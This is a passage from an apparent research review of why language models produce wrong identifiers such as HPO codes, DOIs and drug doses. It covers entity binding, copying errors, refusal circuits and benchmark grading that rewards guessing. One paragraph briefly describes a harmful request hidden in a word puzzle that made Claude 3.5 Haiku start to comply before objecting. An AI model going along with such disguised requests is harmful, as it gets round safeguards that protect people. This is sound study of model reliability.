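A wrong first token can also keep a model from producing digits it could otherwise have recalled. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that many errors in answers from memory begin at the first token. When the researchers supplied the right first token, the models completed the answer and often identified it as correct. Without that help, trying different first characters gained little, because the models favored their own wrong start. If this holds for numbers, starting with a default 1 could keep a model from recalling a figure that is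 partly stored in its weights.

### Drug doses

Knowing the approximate size of a drug dose is often not enough. Digoxin, a heart drug whose effective and toxic doses are close together, comes in tablets of 125 and 250 micrograms, among other strengths. A model that has recalled only "a few hundred micrograms or less" could write either. Both figures are common in medical texts, so the wrong one looks as natural as the right one, but it would double or halve the dose.

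A model can also get the digits right and the size wrong. The smaller tablet contains 0.125 milligrams, and a model that wrote 1.25 milligrams would have all the significant digits right but the dose ten times too high. A dose is correct only if the digits, the decimal point and the unit are all correct, so the model needs both representations.

None of the experiments above tested whether a model can recall a dose. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) mentions that clinical software has failed at comparing doses, where a misread decimal point could be fatal, but cites no study for this. Comparing two doses in a prompt is also a different task from recalling one.

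### Why size does not help with a DOI

The DOI of the retriever paper by Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi ends in 1495040. A network that reads this number in a prompt can represent its size, but an estimate within 2.3% would leave about 68,000 candidates. If a publisher numbers manuscripts in the order they arrive, the number's size is a clue to the date, which the citation already contains, but not to the paper's subject.

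The same is true of ataxia's code, 1251. An error of up to 2.3% leaves every number from 1223 to 1279 possible. No description of ataxia can suggest even that range, whereas "small town" suggests a population of tens of thousands.

The representation of digits is more relevant, because it can hold 0001251 exactly. It probably helps a model copy a code from its prompt, which the models tested on SNOMED CT did almost without error. But it only encodes digits the network already has, so it can't make up for a weak link between ataxia and its code. A sense of the number's size doesn't limit the error in that case either.

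## How values are attached to the right entity

A model that gives ataxia the code for seizure may have guessed the last digit. It may instead have had both codes available and attached one to the wrong symptom. That would be a failure of *binding*, or keeping track of which value belongs to which entity. Researchers have studied binding much more for values in the prompt than for values a model recalls from its weights.

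### Three patients and three record numbers

Suppose a prompt reads: "Adams has record number 418. Baker has record number 735. Clark has record number 296. What is Baker's record number?" The model needs to pick the number that goes with Baker, but it doesn't need to recall any digits because they are all in the prompt.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the network marks both members of a pair with a matching tag, which they call a *binding ID*. In simplified notation:

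activations at a name = f(name) + b(k)

activations at a number = g(number) + c(k)

Here k is 1 for Adams and 418, 2 for Baker and 735, and 3 for Clark and 296. The vectors b(k) and c(k) depend only on k, not on the name or the number. To answer the question, the network looks for the number whose tag matches Baker's.

If this theory is right, researchers can change who has which number without changing the names or the digits. To swap the two tags, they add c(2) − c(1) to the activations at 418 and subtract it from the activations at 735. The table shows the answers the theory predicts.

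| Question about | No change | Tags of 418 and 735 swapped | Tags of Adams and Baker swapped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 418 | 735 | 418 |
| Baker | 735 | 418 | 735 |
| Clark | 296 | 296 | 296 |

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B, an early model from Meta, with prompts that said two people lived in the capitals of two different countries and then asked which city one of them lived in. The model was right 99% to 100% of the time. When the researchers swapped the countries' tags, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%, and swapping the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size barely changed accuracy, so the effect depends on the specific directions of the tags in the activations.

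The researchers also moved the tags closer together. When the two pairs had nearly the same tag, accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing randomly between the two answers. A model can therefore read two record numbers correctly and still mix them up.

Most identifiers are several tokens long, and the evidence for binding IDs is weaker for values of that length. Tags taken from three other tasks worked fairly well on a three-person version of the capitals test, with 71% to 87% accuracy against 33% for guessing. Tags from a fourth task, about biographies, reached only 47%. The biography task was the only one whose values had several tokens, although it may have differed in other ways too.

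### Retrieval by position, name and pointer

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later found that the tags largely encode order. It identified a small part of the activations that mainly represents whether an item came first, second or third, and showed that this part affects which value the model binds to which entity.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how a model could use this order information. The network puts one copy next to the value, as an address, and another at the end of the question, as a pointer. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and fetches the value.

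They tested this on Llama 3 70B with stories about two people who fill containers with drinks. The right answer was "coffee" in the first story and "tea" in the second. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the first. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the network had already retrieved the drink. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the other drink in the first story, because the activations in those layers encoded a location rather than a drink.

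If models look up record numbers in the same way, an error in the pointer would produce another patient's number with every digit correct.

Order works well for two or three entries but poorly for long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 entries and found that they combine three ways of retrieving a value:

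- by *position*, such as "the second entry"
- by *name*, such as "the entry that contains Adams"
- by a *pointer* that leads directly to the value

To test whether the model uses position, name or a pointer, the researchers copied activations between prompts in which each would lead to a different answer. Suppose the original prompt asks for Clark's number, 296. A second prompt lists Baker, Adams and Clark in that order, with new numbers, and asks about Adams. The researchers copy the activations from the end of the second prompt, just before retrieval, into the original prompt. If the model uses position, it gives the second entry in the original list, Baker's 735. If it uses the name, it gives Adams's 418. If the change has no effect, it still gives 296. To detect the pointer, the researchers need a fourth patient in the original prompt, whose number there matches the answer to the second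 prompt.

The pointer is useful because a model processes text from left to right. When a list puts the number before the name ("418: Adams"), as many code tables do, the model can't store the name at the number's position because it hasn't processed the name yet. But it can store a pointer to the number when it reaches the name.

In lists of 20 entries, position dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many of the other answers came from nearby entries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score of entry i as a sum:

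score(i) = position signal, spread around entry P + name signal, if i = L + pointer signal, if i = R

P, L and R are the entries that the three signals favour. This formula reproduced the model's probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all entries as equally likely.

These experiments exaggerate how often models go wrong, because they make the signals conflict. In an ordinary prompt all three point to the same entry, and when the researchers made two of them agree, the model consistently gave the right answer. But with thousands of tokens of filler between the entries, the name signal weakened and position became almost useless for the first half of the list. An imprecise position signal would be especially harmful in a list of HPO terms sorted by code, where seizure comes right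 before ataxia.

The signal a model relies on most depends on how it encodes word order. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 22 open models. Those that use the same standard encoding in every layer relied mostly on position, while newer designs that vary it between layers relied more on names and pointers. Position accounted for 65% of the classified answers in Qwen2.5 72B but 22% in Gemma 4 2B. One of the newer designs was better at finding several items in a long text but worse at telling similar keys apart, so it may confuse neighbouring entries less often and similarly named ones more often.

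### Longer lists and repeated values

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how accuracy falls as a list grows. Each prompt assigned a one-word task to every entity in a list, and the model had to name the task of one entity. The researchers tested 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters and recorded the list length at which each model's accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy with a single entry.

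This threshold ranged from three entries to 24, the longest list in the test. It stayed between three and six for Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, it rose from three for the 0.5-billion version to at least 24 for the 3-billion version, but was 16 for the 7-billion version. The median was three for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer ones, so size alone does not determine the threshold.

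Errors begin well before the threshold. For 11 small models, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of single-entry performance that remains with K entries:

share = 1 / (1 + (K / K₅₀)^β)

K₅₀ is the list length at which a model retains half its performance, and β, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.8, sets how steeply performance declines. With the steepest curve and a K₅₀ of 24, a model would retain 90% of its performance only up to about seven entries. A model with a K₅₀ of 24 would therefore still make frequent mistakes with a list of 15 patients.

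Old values for the same entity also interfere with retrieving the current one. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models a series of values for each key and asked for the last one. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of similar earlier values. It also fell as the value to be retrieved became longer. A patient record that contains several outdated identifiers could cause the same problem.

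Models also have difficulty when one value belongs to two entities. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested them with sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food," in which "food" relates to both people. Models often misread these sentences, although most were nearly perfect when each person had a separate object. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, so stronger models have at least partly overcome this difficulty.

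### Copying one string among others that look like it

After a model finds the right entry, it still has to copy the string. Length alone is no longer much of an obstacle. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang et al., 2026) reports that frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, copy random strings of up to 3,000 letters almost without error. But the models sometimes fail badly on long runs of one letter. When given 300 copies of a letter, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, stopped early or returned nothing.

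Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, explain this by how models keep their place. A model searches the source for the last few tokens it has written and copies whatever follows them. A few letters are enough to identify the place in a random string, but in a repetitive string they match many places, so the model can continue from the wrong one.

To test this, the researchers built strings of length 1,000 by repeating a short block and then altering some tokens at random. The more repetitions they left intact, the less often frontier models copied the string correctly. They found the reason in a small transformer they trained to copy. Its attention sometimes went to the wrong place, where the surrounding text looked similar.

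This suggests that HPO codes could be harder to keep apart than much longer random strings. Suppose a prompt contains HP:0001250, HP:0001251 and HP:0001257. Once a model has written 000 and 125, its last two tokens match all three codes, so it can pick the right final digit only if it has bound the right code to "ataxia". Two random 32-character strings seldom share more than their first character or two, so the rest is easy to copy. Neither copying study tested this, because each prompt contained only one string to copy.

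Older retrieval tests include competing strings, but the strings are random. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) introduced a test that gives the model a list of key-value pairs, all of them UUIDs (random identifiers of 32 hexadecimal digits), and asks for the value that matches a given key. *DENIAHL* (2024) reported that Llama 2 7B found a sentence in a long text almost perfectly but did worse on this test. The two tests also differ in the number of competing entries, so the result does not isolate the effect of random digits.

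*RULER* (2024) found two kinds of error in a model called Yi. When the prompt exceeded 128,000 tokens, Yi sometimes left out some of a UUID's digits. When a long prompt contained similar distractors, it also made binding errors, returning values that belonged to other keys.

The number of close competitors matters more than the amount of text, according to Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. Their simplified model has one right entry, whose attention score is at most γ, and N competitors, whose scores vary randomly around zero with standard deviation σ. If the model can answer only when the right entry gets at least half of the attention, then:

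accuracy ≤ Φ(γ/σ)^N

Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed score is less than x standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the right entry leads the average competitor by two standard deviations. Accuracy can then be at most 98% with one competitor, 79% with ten and 10% with 100, because with more competitors it is more likely that one scores unusually high.

These percentages are only illustrative, because real models have many attention layers and their scores are not independent. The researchers' experiments are consistent with the general idea. In prompts of fixed length, distractors with the same format as the right answer lowered accuracy more than any other kind they tried.

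When Born and colleagues gave models a list of five codes to choose from, hardly any of the answers were nonexistent codes. However, counting nonexistent codes would not detect an answer that copied the wrong code exactly from the list.

### Values recalled from memory

The findings above may not apply when a prompt asks for ataxia's code without supplying it. Feng and Steinhardt distinguish pairs in a prompt, which the model has to bind in its activations, from facts learned in training, which are stored in its weights. Two of the three ways of retrieving a value also have no obvious counterpart in recall from memory. There is no "second entry" if the prompt contains no list, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the pointer retrieves nothing if the value is missing from the prompt. Only retrieval by name resembles factual recall, which also starts from the subject's name. It is therefore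 a hypothesis that recalled codes get swapped for the same reasons as codes in a prompt.

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about values that models have memorized in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They trained probes to predict numerical facts, such as a person's birth year or a town's population, from the activations of four Llama and Qwen models, then checked whether a probe for one attribute also predicted others.

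Some overlap is inevitable, because people born later also tend to start work later. In Wikidata, the correlation between the two years is 0.98. The researchers therefore used partial correlation, which measures how closely A and B are related after allowing for C:

r(A, B | C) = (r(A, B) − r(A, C) × r(B, C)) / √((1 − r(A, C)²) × (1 − r(B, C)²))

The table gives approximate results for Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column shows how well a probe predicted its own attribute after controlling for the other one, and the last column shows how well it predicted the other attribute after controlling for its own.

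| Probe trained on | Own attribute | Other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | above 0.3 | start of career: below 0.2 |
| Start of career | below 0.2 | birth year: above 0.4 |
| Population | above 0.7 | area: below 0.3 |
| Area | below 0.6 | population: above 0.4 |

The probe for the start of a career mostly picked up birth years. In one comparison, it predicted birth years better than the probe trained on them. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the models represent well-known attributes strongly and mix less common ones with related facts. If so, a common attribute is more likely to distort a rarely stated one than the reverse. But their probes detect only linear patterns, so a model might keep two attributes separate in a way they miss.

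The second experiment tested whether numbers in the prompt affect recall. Before asking for the area of Sapporo, for example, the researchers gave the areas of four other places, all between 120 and 135. The models' answers shifted towards the average of the examples, even after allowing for the true value. The shift grew with the number of examples and was larger in smaller models. Probes showed that the examples also changed the larger models' activations, but with less effect on their answers.

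These results concern approximate size, so they don't explain why GPT-4o sometimes replaced a person's birth date with the exact date of their death in *FactNet*. A blurred representation of size would only shift the birth year by some amount. To swap the dates, the model must have stored both correctly and selected the wrong one. GPT-5.2 made the same kind of swap with the LOINC code for MCV.

In the test by Linardon and colleagues, some invented papers had DOIs that led to real but unrelated articles, and these DOIs are harder to interpret. If GPT-4o had confused two similar papers, at least some of the articles should have been on a related subject. It may instead have confused two similar-looking DOIs, or guessed digits that happened to be registered. An invented paper has no correct DOI for comparison, but for real papers with a wrong DOI, researchers could check whether the wrong DOI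 resembles the right one more closely than chance would explain, and whether the two papers are similar. Similar papers would suggest that the model confused the entities, while similar DOIs for unrelated papers would suggest that it confused the codes.

### Why codes may be easier to swap than descriptions

Many words in a description of ataxia do not fit seizure. If a model starts to describe the wrong condition, the question and the words it has already written about coordination make it more likely to return to ataxia. With codes, only the final token determines whether the model has given the one for ataxia or the one for seizure. Nothing the model writes afterwards depends on that token, so the rest of the answer is just as fluent if the model gives the wrong code.

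A description's meaning also helps indicate which term it belongs to. "Loss of coordination" is close in meaning to "ataxia", so a model could match the two even if it had not retained which description was listed with which term. The code HP:0001251 has no such similarity to "ataxia", which fits the embedding results of Pericharla and colleagues.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument by putting the values in the prompt. Accuracy falls when distractors share the target's format, when keys resemble each other and when binding tags are close together. But these experiments did not test whether models are less likely to swap values that have a meaning of their own. A direct test would give a model the same 20 symptoms twice, once with short descriptions and once with codes that differ by a digit, and count how often it returned another symptom's entry each time.

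To test whether similar codes cause swaps in recall from memory, researchers could train small models on invented symptoms whose codes are either consecutive or widely scattered, with equal exposure to each. If the models gave another symptom's code more often when the codes were consecutive, even after accounting for matches expected from random digits, similarity between codes would be a cause of the swaps.

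## Why the model answers instead of saying it does not know

A model that never learned ataxia's code, or retrieved the code for seizure by mistake, could still avoid a false answer by saying it does not know, as chatbots sometimes do. Researchers have found parts of the network that influence this choice, and many of these parts respond to whether the model recognizes the subject of the question.

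### Features that recognize an entity

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that are active at the last token of the name in one group but not in the other. For features that signal a known entity, the score was

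separation = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. In the smaller model, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same pair separates the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

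To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every question. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, it declined far fewer than usual. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer, for example about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it normally declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the features had to be strengthened by about twice the size of the residual stream.

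The features also affect recall. Attention heads that extract facts attend more to the names of known entities, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known entities.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the chat format, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. In a chat, it apologized and said it could find no record of him.

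"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" proposes that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in every chat and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the model recognizes a name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress this group, and the model answers. Strengthening the "known" features in a question about Batkin, an unfamiliar name, made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified".

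Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features, however, did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The most relevant example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is a citation. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name any. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and weakening them enough made the model decline. The model had recognized Karpathy and answered without knowing which papers were his.

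### A familiar disease with an unlearned code

The same problem is more extreme with the code for ataxia. Names of symptoms are far more common in text than their codes, so the word "ataxia" should strongly activate the features for known entities. But that activation is almost no evidence that the weights hold 0001251. If recognition suppresses refusal, the risk of an invented code is particularly high when the model knows the entity but hasn't learned its identifier. With a very obscure syndrome, the model might not recognize the name and so decline to answer.

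Neither study tested codes, so this is an inference. But recognition guarantees little under the definition that Ferrando and colleagues use, since a model can meet it by getting two facts about a player right, even if it gets all the others wrong.

They also found a signal more relevant to questions about codes. One feature in an earlier Gemma chat model responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its activity just before an answer separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. This activity therefore gives some information about whether the answer will be wrong, but too little to rely on.

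Errors about familiar subjects also seem hard to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject from wrong answers that do not. Training a model to decline 1,000 questions that produced the second kind of error had little effect on questions that produced the first kind, and the model declined only 28% of them. Even after training on 1,000 questions that produced the first kind, it declined only 33% of new ones. The paper attributes this to the activations behind these errors, which differ from subject to subject, so the model has no common pattern to learn.

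Whether a model declines to answer depends on what the question asks for, as well as on whether the model recognizes the entity. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up subjects, using 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The models should always have declined, but how often they did varied by relation.

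The researchers explain this by how *linear* a relation is, meaning how well a single formula can turn the network's representation of any subject (s) into its representation of the answer (o):

ô = W s + b

They fitted W and b on real examples, such as landmarks and their countries, and tested the formula on others:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

Lu and colleagues used cosine similarity to score how much closer a linear formula gets to the answer than the subject alone does. In their examples, the score is 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.62 for a company's chief executive. The higher the score, the more often models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation lets the model easily produce a plausible answer for any subject, even one it has never seen.

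The correlations reported by Lu and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to decline when a relation is less linear. The relation between a symptom and its code should be far from linear, because no formula can derive 0001251 from "ataxia", so models should be relatively likely to decline when asked for a code. This would fit the test by Boudourides, in which gpt-4.1-mini usually left the DOI blank. But Lu and colleagues did not test identifiers, and their correlations do not establish the mechanism. Relations also differ in other ways, such as how many plausible answers they have.

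### Whether answering or declining is the default

In the Anthropic study, a chat starts out inclined towards refusal, and recognition overrides it. In November 2026, Kazei reported the opposite for Qwen3-1.7B.

Many tests of whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know compare easy facts with events after the model's training data ends. A model that declines the recent questions may lack the facts, or it may be reacting to the date. Kazei therefore added a third group, obscure older facts that were probably in the training data. His 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema.

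| Questions about | Number | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known older facts | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure older facts | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| Facts from after the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model answered all 296 older questions and got more than half of them wrong. For example, it confidently gave the wrong name when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger). Nearly all its refusals opened with a remark about its knowledge cutoff, and nearly all the recent questions mention a year. Recent dates, rather than missing knowledge alone, seem to trigger refusal in this model. A question about an HPO code contains no date, so it lacks this apparent trigger.

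Kazei then trained a probe to distinguish upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers and used its direction to steer the model. He added the direction once, at the end of the prompt. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each kind. Steering strength is relative to the average size of the activations, and negative values steer the model away from refusal.

| Original response | Result measured | −1.2 | No push | +0.9 | +1.8 |
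|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Is a refusal overall | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is a refusal overall | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Is a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Is still correct | 93% | 100% | 57% | 53% |

The refusal direction controls how a response opens, not the knowledge behind it. Pushing the model's activations towards refusal changed the opening of nearly all the wrong answers, but most still went on to state a false fact. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its activations, also produced a refusal only about a third of the time. Pushing away from refusal turned most refusals into false answers, so the model had not been withholding facts that it knew.

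Kazei also searched 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder for one that marks confabulation. He found features for the wording of refusals but none for confabulation. He describes confabulation as an ordinary attempt to answer, with the fact missing. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so it could have missed a confabulation feature.

The disagreement with the Anthropic study probably comes from differences between models. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B had about the same overall accuracy on Kazei's questions, but of the recent questions they did not answer correctly, Llama declined 97.5% and Qwen 37%. On PopQA, a set of general factual questions, Llama declined 63% and Qwen 2%. Kazei suspects that post-training causes the difference, although these models differ in other ways too. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested whether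 models recognize particular people, also found that some models often declined while others always produced a confident biography.

Kazei's models are small, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and his results may not hold for the much larger models most people use. An automated check of the 400 recent questions that had no verified answer flagged 22 with a wrong answer or a false premise and 43 that were ambiguous. These flaws could change whether a response counts as correct or wrong, but they would not change the number of refusals, so they do not affect the zeros in the table.

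A study of ten somewhat larger models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, suggests how an answer can win even when the network has signs that it should not. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured each model's inclination just before it wrote its first token:

margin = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins an abstention

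In 97.6% of cases, the sign of this margin matched what the model did next. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the networks had registered that information was missing. But for 27% of those questions, it still favoured an answer.

The researchers traced the margin to about 5% of each network's attention heads and feed-forward layers. The parts that promote an answer tend to act before those that promote abstention, which mostly act in the last fifth of the network and are often too weak to reverse the result. Making the abstention parts up to three times stronger cut unwarranted answers by about a third, but the models also declined 42% of answerable questions, up from 32%. Even making those parts 1,000 times stronger did not eliminate unwarranted answers.

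These results apply directly to Angelman's syndrome, which has no HPO code. They may not apply to ataxia, which does have one, because Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

### When the format calls for a number

In court documents, "Case No." is almost always followed by a number and hardly ever by "I don't know", so almost every likely next token is a digit. The same is true after "HP:" or the first part of a DOI. Even if the network has a signal of doubt, the words that would express it are very unlikely at that point.

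Lindsey and colleagues saw a related effect when they hid a harmful request in a word puzzle. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply and objected only when it started a new sentence. In the middle of a list, it was very likely to continue to the end of the clause or sentence, and telling it not to use punctuation delayed the objection further. The test involved harm rather than missing knowledge, but grammar would similarly make it hard for a model to interrupt a reference to express doubt. By the time a model reaches the DOI, it has already written a title and a list of authors, and a DOI has no natural place to express doubt partway through. This may be one reason why GPT-4o attached DOIs to nearly all the papers it had invented.

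Instructions can also leave a model no way to say it does not know. Hier and colleagues told their models to return only a code, so part of the high error rate for HPO codes is due to the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 gave three false birthdays in response to a less strict prompt, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". This wording allows the model not to answer, but it gives a format only for answering.

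Requiring a specific answer format does not always make a model answer. When asked about Michael Batkin and told to reply in one word, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a two-sentence apology. In the tests by Born and colleagues, requiring a code for every marked phrase also made little difference, although the conditions differed in other ways. A cleaner test would compare requests for the same codes with and without "unknown" as a permitted answer.

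Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming errors too much on awkward openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on", because their bounds on the error rate hold whether or not a model writes one word at a time. The format affects whether a model that lacks a reliable answer can say so.

### Why guessing pays under ordinary grading

Post-training could teach a model to abstain more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

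guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstain: 0

When a test gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, guessing earns a higher score on average if the guess has any chance of being right, even 1 in 18,988. This grading also rewards unnecessary detail, because a test that asks for a date marks "sometime in autumn" as wrong. This fits the finding by Yona and colleagues that models tend to give specific wrong answers instead of vaguer correct ones.

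Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a false claim.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and each wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess then has the expected score

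p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. The table gives the expected score of a guess, compared with zero for abstaining.

| What the model has narrowed the code to | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
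| 100 equally likely codes | 0.01 | −0.98 | −2.96 | −8.90 |
| Two equally likely codes | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| One code with 90% probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the grading can matter. In OpenAI's summary of the argument, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models from 2025:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
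|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

The argument identifies the best strategy on such tests, but does not show that training makes models adopt it. Developers do not necessarily train on these benchmarks, and according to the summary itself, evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They can have an indirect effect if developers prefer versions of a model that score well. Grading also cannot be what first causes the guesses, since Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a sport for Michael Batkin when it was continuing text, as a base model does. And companies that face the same benchmarks have produced models that behave very differently, such as Llama and Qwen.

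The reward for blindly guessing an arbitrary code is also tiny. A model that guessed at random among the existing HPO codes would gain about one point if tested on the whole catalogue. The incentive to guess is much stronger for questions with a few plausible answers, so if grading causes models to invent codes, it probably does so by encouraging a general habit of answering.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are crude. A grader that uses them treats a code with one wrong digit the same as a completely invented one, and it has no category for an answer that describes ataxia correctly but leaves out the code.

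### How often recent models abstain, and what their confidence is worth

More capable models do not necessarily abstain more. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, early models that reason before answering, declined to answer more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It suggested that reasoning might help a model notice what it does not know. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, abstained on only 1% of the questions.

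GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, showed a similar pattern. According to the blog Live in the Future, it got 57% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest score until then, but when the model did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. By the same measure, the SimpleQA figures work out to 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini, though the tests differ. None of these figures is specific to codes or other identifiers.

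Partial knowledge makes it harder for a model to decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can say it doesn't know, but one with some knowledge has to judge whether it has enough to answer. GPT-4o has partial knowledge of HPO codes and gets 8.8% of them right. It could avoid nearly all its errors by declining every question, but to keep its correct answers, it would have to distinguish them from the wrong ones.

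The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words are a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In Kazei's test of Qwen3-1.7B, they averaged about 0.90 per token for correct answers and 0.86 for the others, with much overlap. Refusals also had high probabilities, because their wording was predictable.

The activations can be more informative than the question's text, but the difference varies by model. On PopQA, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B predicted whether an answer would be correct 25 percentage points better than a classifier given only the text of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage was four points. When Kazei applied Llama's probe to other sets of questions, it kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, so it had detected something general about whether the model knows an answer.

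It is still unclear whether confidence is less reliable for numbers than for names, because none of these studies reports the two separately. The predictable parts of a code could make a model look more certain than it is. For example, if a model gives "HP:", "000", "125" and the final "1" probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.60, the average per token (the geometric mean) is 0.68, but the probability of the whole code is 0.21.

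A code has only one correct form, so the probability of a complete code could be easier to interpret than the probability of a description. A model that is sure what ataxia means may divide its probability among "poor coordination", "loss of coordination" and many other wordings, which makes each one look uncertain.

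## What reduces the errors, and what that shows about their causes

A remedy that works is evidence about what caused the errors. Wang and colleagues got Llama 2 to reproduce nearly all the HPO codes by training it on them, which supports lack of exposure as a cause. Switching off neurons associated with citation errors left DOIs almost unchanged, so those neurons explain little of the DOI errors. Other remedies add tools or checks around the model that let it look up the answer, make the answer less specific, restrict it to valid codes or flag probable inventions.

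### Looking up the answer

If missing knowledge were the only cause of these errors, a model that can search the web should make almost none when it writes a reference. Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch tested this in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The models could search the web and had to write each reference in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists.

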